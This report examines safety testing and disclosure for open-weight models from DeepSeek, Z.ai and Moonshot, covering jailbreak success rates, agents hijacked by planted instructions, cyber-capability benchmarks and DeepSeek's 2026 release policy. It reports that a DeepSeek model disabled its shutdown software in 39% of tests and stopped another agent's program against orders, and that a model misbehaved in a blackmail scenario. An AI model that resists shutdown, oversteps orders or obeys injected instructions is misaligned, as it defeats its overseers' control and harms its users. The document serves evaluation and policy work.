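Monitored access is better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. If the developer finds customers using the model to break into networks, it has a strong reason to keep the weights closed. Thinking Machines said it would publish a fuller framework with evaluations, criteria for access and conditions for stopping. In its launch announcement for Inkling 2 Small, the company did not specify what result from the outside tests would stop it from releasing the weights the following week.

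## DeepSeek: from unpublished tests to conditions for release

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face without applying for access. The MIT licence lets people modify the model and sell products built on it, as long as they keep the licence notice.

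*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report published with the model's weights, covers safety in a few sentences. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek rewarded the model for being helpful and harmless, and checked both its reasoning steps and its final answers for harmful content. The report includes no refusal scores and no tests of whether R1 could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The only effect of R1's safety training that DeepSeek measured was a lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. R1 scored 63.7%, while DeepSeek's earlier model V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek explained that the training made R1 refuse some of the questions, and that R1 would have scored over 70% without it. DeepSeek did not report how often R1 refused harmful questions.

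DeepSeek had promised more than this a month earlier, when it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The signatories agreed to red-team for severe threats and to be open about what their most advanced models can and can't do. Singer found the wording close to that of the commitments mostly Western companies had made in Seoul earlier that year.

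### What outsiders found in 2025

Within two weeks of the release, researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025). They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and used an automated method to get them past R1's refusals. All 50 succeeded, compared with 96% against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% against GPT-4o and 26% against o1-preview.

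All 50 attacks on R1 succeeded, but with a sample that small, R1 might still resist up to about 6% of such attacks, which would still be little protection. The comparison with Llama is more useful for judging marginal risk. Meta had published Llama's weights six months earlier, and R1 complied with only two more harmful requests than Llama did. Someone who wanted harmful text from a downloadable model could already get it, although R1's better reasoning may have made its answers more practical.

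Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model was the worst the company had tested at withholding rare information relevant to biological weapons. He also said he didn't think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, released no scores, so outsiders could not check either statement.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published a much fuller study, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. The models it tested included R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models in the study. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, by planting hostile instructions in the material they read. Agents built on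 R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading US models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in simulations.

CAISI is part of a government that regards Chinese AI as a strategic rival, so a replication by another group would be useful. Cisco's result does agree with CAISI's, however. Publishing weights doesn't by itself explain R1's poor resistance to jailbreaks, since gpt-oss resisted known jailbreaks well in OpenAI's tests, though those tests used different prompts.

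The jailbreak results matter more to companies that build products on R1 and expect it to keep refusing harmful requests than to skilled attackers. The agent results matter even more to these companies, because a hijacked agent usually harms its own user. DeepSeek could have warned them by publishing a page of test results in January.

### The Nature paper

On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek had expanded its account of safety in response to the reviewers. The supplementary material includes a safety report with results from public and in-house tests, in several languages and under jailbreak attacks.

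DeepSeek concluded that R1's own safety was moderate, at about the level of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that it rose to a superior standard when the model was combined with the company's risk control system. That system is a service-level safeguard, so only the moderate rating applies to people who download the weights. DeepSeek also acknowledges that a jailbroken R1 could write plans for making explosives, that better reasoning could make those plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections.

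This improved on the January report and shows that peer review can lead a developer to disclose information it had left out. But it came almost eight months after DeepSeek released the weights, when companies had long since built R1 into their products.

### Tests that DeepSeek kept private

The safety report in Nature mainly concerns how R1 responds to harmful requests. DeepSeek seems to have studied a separate question, whether its models have dangerous capabilities, without telling the public. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the company had run internal evaluations of severe risks from its models. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, add that the scope and timing of the tests were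 unknown and that DeepSeek could not be reached for comment.

Chang and Hsiao also report an explanation from Sarah Sun, director of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore. She thinks that American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money, and that Chinese companies avoid discussing risks because regulators and investors in China are less likely to accept a model that its own developer has called risky.

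If Sun is right, a Chinese developer would keep quiet whether its results were good or bad, so outsiders can't tell from DeepSeek's silence whether it had found something alarming. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had named R1-0528 and a version of V3 in a warning that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. DeepSeek's own results might have helped others judge how serious the risk was.

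At about the same time, DeepSeek put a general account of its methods online. Chow notes in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the Chinese government was tightening its oversight of the industry. In the document, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek says that it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its training data, adds specially written safety examples in later training, and runs safety assessments and red-teaming. It gives no results for any of these. It also says that it publishes a comprehensive technical report for each model, although R1's first report contained almost nothing about safety.

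DeepSeek published the weights of V3.2, its next major release, in December 2025, a year after it signed the safety commitments. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without reporting them. Röttger had raised the same uncertainty about Mistral 7B.

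Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. He objected because some later open-weight model will be, and its developer has to find this out before publishing the weights. He also argued that if Chinese developers appear careless, American companies have an excuse to cut corners too. Published results could weaken that excuse, so by his reasoning DeepSeek does some harm by not publishing any, even if its private tests were thorough.

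### V4 and two outside assessments

The question became more pressing as DeepSeek's models improved. In April 2026 the company released preview versions of V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller V4-Flash, again under the MIT licence. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* describes V4-Pro as the largest open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek estimated that it trailed the leading closed models by three to six months.

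A gap that short offers little reassurance, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, nine months before V4 came out. If DeepSeek's estimate also held for biology, V4-Pro might already have passed the level at which OpenAI added special safeguards to a hosted product. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in one field, so a direct test would be useful.

On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model that it says outperforms V4-Pro at lower cost. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page lists it under the MIT licence too. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with core members from Tsinghua University, then tested a version from 17 October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of the model as an agent to test whether it would exceed its instructions,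 evade oversight or manipulate people.

The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including one about blackmail. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere with that program.

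Deployers can act on the shutdown result by adding a sentence to the system prompt. This remedy is easy to apply once people know about it, which makes the case for publishing such findings stronger than the 39% figure alone would. The exact percentages deserve less weight because, according to Fangcun, the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, and it may behave differently in ordinary use.

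Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It used the public API, so it tested the hosted service rather than a downloaded copy. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, points out in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open-weight models give outside researchers more to examine than closed ones do. Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argues that safety training is not enough and that someone must also monitor agents while they run. With a downloaded model, the deployer has to provide that monitoring.

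DeepSeek itself commissioned the other assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which appeared on 26 November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. It states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed beforehand on a payment that did not depend on the outcome. As described, these terms are better than METR's for gpt-oss, since METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. They make it hard for a developer to suppress a bad result, though the developer can still choose whom to hire and which model to submit.

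The assessment came late. Judging by its name, the model version dates from 13 August, 15 weeks before the report. DeepSeek had announced that from 14 September its API would answer requests for V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash. The assessment was therefore most useful to people running their own copies of V4-Pro, though it could not inform their decision to start using it.

### The policy of December 2026

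On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its systemic risk policy in the transparency centre on its website. Systemic risk here means severe and widespread harm from highly capable models. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu 刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives one of the fullest accounts. The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

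DeepSeek places each new model at one of three levels by comparing it with existing models. According to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), it does this separately for each area because a model with a modest overall ranking can still be unusually good at something dangerous. At level 2 and above, DeepSeek also carries out a red-line analysis to determine whether the risk remaining after precautions would exceed what the company considers acceptable. The table combines accounts from Liu, the technology site ITHome and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

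| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for release | Further conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment | Tests without service-level safeguards |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models offered through controlled channels | Red-line analysis, strict precautions and explicit approval | The same tests, approval by the ethics committee, and consideration of a staged release |
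| L3 | Equal to or above those leading models | Red-line analysis, and no release if the risk is unacceptable | The same tests, committee approval, and a sufficient safety margin recorded internally |

The safety margin is the distance between the remaining risk and the red line. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, substitute another version or restrict some of its abilities.

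DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website or API and whether to publish its weights. Mistral had staged the release of Large 4 a few weeks earlier, and Thinking Machines had made a similar distinction in July, but neither had published a rule tying each release channel to a measured level of capability.

DeepSeek's new AI Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts, but the published accounts mention no permanent outside member. All the members work for the company that wants to release the models, though those who work on security or law may well resist a risky release.

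### One model under the rules

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that solves 60 out of 100 hacking tasks, while the strongest open-weight model solves 50 and the leading closed model solves 80. If DeepSeek's model scores below other open-weight models in the other three areas, it is L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for the rest.

To offer the model through its API, DeepSeek has to do a red-line analysis for cyberattacks, take precautions and get approval. It can rely on its filters, logs and account bans to reduce the risk. To release the weights, it has to test the model with those protections off in all four areas, including the three where the model is only L1. The committee then has to approve publication, and DeepSeek has to consider releasing the model in stages. The company might well launch the API version and hold back the weights while it makes changes.

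If the model solved 80 tasks instead of 60, it would be rated L3, and DeepSeek would keep the weights private unless it could show a sufficient margin. A high score in one area is enough for this, regardless of the rest of the model's profile.

Now suppose the model solves 60 tasks, as before, but while the committee is deliberating, a rival publishes an open-weight model that solves 65. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 for cyberattacks, even though its weights haven't changed. It still has to pass the applicable assessment, but according to accounts of the policy, it no longer needs the committee's approval. Rivals' release dates had affected the case for gpt-oss in the same way.

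The reference models also improve over time. If the leading closed model improves from 80 tasks to 90, a model that solves 82 goes from L3 to L2. DeepSeek may even supply the reference model, since V4.1-Flash had the highest Cyber Index score of the open-weight models in Mistral's chart. The red-line analysis at L2 could stop the gradual escalation that Wallace and colleagues warned about, because a red line is supposed to stay fixed when competitors improve.

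Models are also harder to rank on loss of control than on hacking, where two models can attempt the same tasks and the one that solves more ranks higher. For loss of control, DeepSeek sensibly distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to do so. But tendencies depend heavily on circumstances. Fangcun's test gave 39% or 2% for the same model, depending on a single instruction, and it isn't obvious which figure DeepSeek should compare with a rival's. Good tendencies are also poor grounds for publishing weights, since fine-tuning can change them.

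### Filters off, refusals still on

According to press accounts, DeepSeek tests candidates for open release with the service-level safeguards switched off. The accounts do not mention adversarial fine-tuning or any other attempt to remove the refusals trained into the weights. If DeepSeek makes no such attempt, it could mistake refusals for low capability.

The error could put a model at the wrong level. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on the company's free-response biology questions until OpenAI removed its refusals. A DeepSeek model that refused such questions could be rated L1 even though it was capable of answering them correctly.

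This may not happen in practice. R1's refusals were so easy to get around in 2025 that a competent tester would have missed little because of them, and many cybersecurity tests don't trigger refusals. DeepSeek may also use jailbreaks or retraining without describing them in a summary. But as DeepSeek's safety training improves, the filter-free model and the altered one will tend to differ more, and a test that only removes filters will become less informative.

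Refusals by the reference models cause the opposite error. If the leading closed models refuse parts of a test, as Mistral says they did on one security benchmark, DeepSeek's model would seem to reach L3 too early, and the rules would be stricter than intended. A fair comparison needs estimates of what each model can do without refusals. DeepSeek can get these for open-weight rivals by modifying the models, but probably not for closed ones.

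### What an outsider can check

After DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test how it compares with other open-weight models. They can also see whether the API version came out first. If DeepSeek never publishes the weights, outsiders will notice, but they may not know whether the reason was safety or money.

The public can't check the most important decision. For an L3 model, DeepSeek has to document the safety margin in what Yicai Global describes as traceable internal written records. The public would see only that the weights had been released, and couldn't tell whether the committee had found a wide margin, found a narrow one, or placed the model at L2, where it didn't need to show a margin.

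DeepSeek also largely uses its own judgement to decide where the red lines go. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, quotes the company as saying that the lines rest mainly on expert opinion about frontier safety and on an international discussion that is still developing. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that DeepSeek regards the rules as precautionary commitments until regulation is settled, and expects to revise them. Revision is reasonable in such a young field, but outsiders can't judge a change to a line they have never seen. METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI's private thresholds for High.

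Internal records still have some value, because staff who have to write down why a release is safe may think harder about it, and a regulator or court could later ask for them. But they don't help outside users, such as a hospital deciding whether to install the model.

DeepSeek could make the policy much easier to check without revealing anything useful to an attacker. With each release, it could publish less than a page stating the model's level in each of the four areas, the reference models used, and whether the tests included removing refusals. Outsiders could then compare the stated levels with their own results and ask for an explanation if they differed. For an L3 model, DeepSeek could also let an organisation such as Concordia AI read the margin analysis and publish an opinion on it.

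The policy is still a considerable advance on the R1 report. DeepSeek now says publicly that it might withhold weights, names the risks that would lead it to do so, and accepts that the filters on its hosted service are no evidence that a downloaded model is safe. Critics can hold the company to these statements, which they could not do when it said only that it did safety assessments. Liu notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

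DeepSeek did not announce that it was closing any particular model. Its release two days earlier, on 1 December, did not test the policy either. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes that release as the software DeepSeek uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips, with no new model. According to Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, the code should make it easier for other Chinese companies to use domestic hardware. Such software can let more people use an existing model, but levels based on capability don't reflect that change.

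### Alibaba, Tencent and the limits of acting alone

Other Chinese developers have tried to make the weights themselves less useful to attackers. According to the Actualno article, Alibaba and Tencent had recently released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities. If this works, people can still download the models, which is an advantage over DeepSeek's approach. How well the protection lasts depends on whether the companies removed the ability, which is hard to do without harming ordinary programming, or only trained the models to refuse hacking tasks. Either company could show this by publishing its model's scores before and after retraining meant to restore the ability.

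These companies still rarely publish any safety results. The same article cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found such results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers.

If DeepSeek kept its best weights private, that would protect people only to the extent that its competitors also limited their releases. Inc. Russia names Alibaba and Moonshot AI as the obvious alternatives for customers who need to run a model on their own premises, and attackers could turn to them too.

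## GLM-5.2: what outside testers can find after release

Outsiders can test a model that anyone can download, even when its developer says little about safety. They ran several such tests on GLM-5.2. Z.ai, which had helped write the open-weight risk framework with Concordia AI, published the weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI, a US body, judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at that time (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

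Z.ai claimed strong coding results in its announcement. According to CAISI, the company reported no results of its own on cyberattack capabilities, resistance to hijacking, or how the model handles harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. These omissions are hard to reconcile with the framework Z.ai co-wrote, under which developers should estimate what a modified copy could do.

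### SaferAI's evaluation

SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive cybersecurity and in dual-use biology, which covers work that could serve either medicine or weapons. It compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the two closed models and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it.

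Opus 4.7's refusal to complete the cyber benchmark weakens the capability comparison a little, but not the refusal finding. Opus 4.7's full ability must be estimated from something else, so the finding of a few months' gap in cybersecurity presumably rests mostly on GPT-5.5.

How often a model refuses depends heavily on how testers phrase the request. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused none of 10 other tasks, which had no openly malicious framing and each gave it up to 300 turns to develop a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

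Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a larger set of cyber tasks on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and also found that safeguards hardly hindered its testing.

GLM-5.2 therefore seems to refuse people who state bad intentions and help those who don't. An experienced attacker would rarely need to state them, and a defender may make the same requests, since confirming that a flaw is real can require building an exploit. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Helping with every task is not clearly a fault in cybersecurity, but it is harder to justify in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other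 Chinese models but much more often than US ones.

### From the hosted service to the weights

SaferAI ran its tests through Z.ai's hosted service, so its results apply most directly to the model as Z.ai's customers received it. Neither the model nor any filter in front of it stopped the tasks.

If the service refused nothing, the downloadable weights would most likely refuse nothing on the same tasks either. A filter can block an answer that the model would have given, but it can't make the model answer a question it would have refused. The inference assumes that Z.ai serves the weights it publishes and adds no hidden instructions that make the model more compliant. CAISI's test supports the inference, because CAISI ran the weights from Hugging Face on its own servers and saw no refusals on its exploit tasks.

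If the hosted service had refused everything, however, SaferAI could not have told whether the refusals came from the weights or from a filter that people who download the model would not have. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compares results for Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, on Moonshot's own service and with the official weights running on another company's servers. The service left 70% of a set of harmless prompts unanswered, mostly because a filter returned nothing, compared with 4% for the weights. In a scenario that gives a model a motive for blackmail, Kimi K3 misbehaved in 4% of runs on the service and in 22% to 26% of runs with the weights.

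Agarwal did the audit alone, and Moonshot had not yet replied to it. He also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning in the second setup, so the filter may not explain the whole difference in the blackmail scenario. Still, someone who tested only the service would have misjudged what a downloader gets.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, so a copy retrained to remove its refusals would probably do little better on them. The capability scores are therefore more informative about altered copies than gpt-oss-120b's zero on OpenAI's biology questions was. Retraining GLM-5.2 on hacking or biology could raise its ability further, but CAISI did not try this. CAISI left the model's own safeguards in place throughout and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

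### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026 UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. For each open model, AISI looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to others that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

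The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

These comparisons give the headline figure of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That figure fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. UK AISI gives the cyber range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

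A gap measured in months can also mean a large difference in ability. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon test that asks models to build exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. UK AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

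It also warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from the estimate, which covers only cyber capability. UK AISI's "4 to 7 months" therefore provides some confirmation of SaferAI's "a few months" for cybersecurity, but none for biology.

### Kimi K3: a test before the weights came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its website and API on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives dozens of capability scores but no safety test results. It warns that the model can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Moonshot published further details of its evaluations in a technical report released with the weights.

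UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together between the two dates. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. The table combines their figures with those in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome in ExploitBench, means the attacker can run any program on the target.

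| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution (of 41) | Average steps reached in The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 |
| Most cyber-capable US models, average | 76% | 20 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well below the best closed models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the leading open-weight model in this field. In one of ten runs, it finished the whole attack on a simulated network that no one was defending. UK AISI and CAISI take this as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

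The comparison with GLM-5.2 is the most relevant to marginal risk, and it shows that publishing Moonshot's weights would add some risk. The rules DeepSeek adopted that December would have required approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee for a model in this position. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as planned. Nothing published suggests that the assessment was meant to affect the release date or did so.

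The assessment was also narrower than the two institutes' earlier work. They ran only selected cyber tests, which they attributed to how Kimi K3 was hosted, and estimated the model's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench results also vary somewhat between setups. GLM-5.2 scored about 24% in this assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, a larger difference than expected from the 0.9-point standard error.

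### How far outsiders can replace the developer

In one respect, open weights give testers better access than they usually get to a closed model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its internal activity and written reasoning, and can make a version with minimal safeguards. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks companies to provide all three to outside evaluators, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The developer of an open-weight model also can't cut a tester off. By contrast, OpenAI revoked Agarwal's key over the biology questions he was sending to its models, which he used for comparison and as graders.

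UK AISI estimates that one long run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, so ten runs would cost less than $500. It costs more to hire experts to build the range and people who can interpret the results. Hardware is also a growing obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, its files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Few universities or non-profits have that many to spare. They can rent access to the model from a hosting company, but then they have to trust that company's settings.

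Outside testers can also correct a developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private, so Z.ai could not have trained on the questions.

Outside testers don't always agree. Nine days after the release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 comparable to leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI found it significantly less capable than the strongest US models. Both findings may be right, because CAISI's tests emphasize exploiting flaws more than finding them. A company that read only the first result could easily have overestimated the model.

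Outsiders mostly can't discover how the developer made the model. Graphistry suggested that Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a practice called distillation. The Decoder offers a similar explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include few examples of advanced hacking, and a model trained on them might be good at ordinary programming but weak at exploits. Both suggestions are unproven. The second matters for safety if it is true, because someone with the missing examples might be able to fill the gap by fine-tuning. Moonshot could settle the question by describing its training data. Only Z.ai can say whether it filtered hazardous biology out of GLM-5.2's training data, or whether it had run tests like SaferAI's and released the model anyway.

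The greatest weakness of outside testing is that the results come after release. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the release, which is fast for this kind of work. Its report gives Z.ai's stock market value on 17 July, so that version can't have been published until at least a month after the weights came out. News of SaferAI's results followed in August, the month Z.ai announced its next model. By then, companies had chosen GLM-5.2 without these results, and anyone planning to misuse it could already have downloaded a copy.

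Testing one model may still influence how its developer releases the next. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Security partners vetted by Z.ai took part in the evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, one of them ExploitBench. Z.ai's stated reason for the delay was the new model's skill at exploiting flaws, not the outside testers' findings.

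The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so an independent replication would be valuable. They published their results on 29 September, about a month after the weights were due.

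## What developers are asked to disclose and how many do

Outsiders published their tests of GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, but they still couldn't say how Z.ai had trained the model or which safety tests Z.ai had run. Z.ai could have disclosed both when it published the weights. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have proposed what developers should disclose at release, and some have counted how many do.

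### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) proposed in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers publish two sets of safety results, one for the model with its safeguards and one for a version without them. (They wrote the paper at FAR.AI, which later tested Inkling for Thinking Machines.) The version without safeguards should comply with every request it can fulfil, and should otherwise be at least as capable as the version with them. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so a version without safeguards may not exist at any point in training, and the developer then has to make one.

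Tests of what a model refuses to do and tests of what it can do can each mislead on their own. Refusals can hide a model's abilities, as they did in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss. A model that answers every question about pathogens looks dangerous, but its answers may be useless to an attacker.

Bowen and colleagues think a developer can probably publish a model's weights if the version without safeguards shows no dangerous capabilities. In that case, they treat weak refusals mainly as a warning to strengthen the safeguards before the next, more capable model. If the version without safeguards does show dangerous capabilities, reliable refusals may justify a restricted API, but the researchers call publishing the weights "clearly unsafe".

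On this view, the decision to publish weights depends almost entirely on the result without safeguards. That seems broadly right, though "clearly unsafe" leaves out marginal risk.

Reporting on two versions of a model, one with safeguards and one without, suits closed models better than open ones. Bowen and colleagues count a host's filters among the safeguards, so a developer could publish results for its filtered service and for a copy without refusals, but omit the version that ordinary downloaders run. A developer that also hosts its model therefore needs to report on at least three versions: the hosted service, the weights as published, and the weights with refusals removed. Wallace and colleagues also tested a copy of gpt-oss that they had trained further in dangerous skills.

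Describing a version as unprotected isn't enough either. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had tested Llama 3.1 models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude without saying how often they refused. In its review of gpt-oss, METR (2025) asked for refusal rates before and after the hostile retraining, which would let readers check whether the developer had removed the refusals.

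### How hard the testers tried

A low score on a capability test may mean that the model is weak, or only that the testers made little effort. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the many methods testers could try. Besides fine-tuning a model, an attacker can merge it with another, compress it, or delete parts of the network, and researchers have shown that each of these can weaken safeguards. There is no standard procedure for testing against these attacks. Even the results of a simple fine-tuning attack depend on the choice of training examples and on how long the attacker trains.

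Casper and colleagues also find that safeguards appear stronger when their designers test them than when other teams do. Designers often report that a safeguard survives hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack, the best safeguards last for several hundred training steps.

These two figures are closer than they look, because one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 500 steps would cover 8,000 examples. Developers could avoid this confusion by also stating the effort in money or computing time. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that withstands that many steps can still be cheap to remove.

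### Where a model's behaviour came from

A company that builds on a downloaded model may not know which other models shaped that model. To address this, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that developers fill in a form called a "safety card" and publish it with the weights.

In this part of the card, the developer names the base model and any other model whose outputs influenced training, even if no weights were copied. The other model might have written training examples, rated answers, or served as a pattern to imitate. Chae and colleagues worry that a model can pick up another model's refusal habits or blind spots this way without anyone downstream knowing. Outsiders could only guess whether Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of closed models, which this disclosure would have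 told them.

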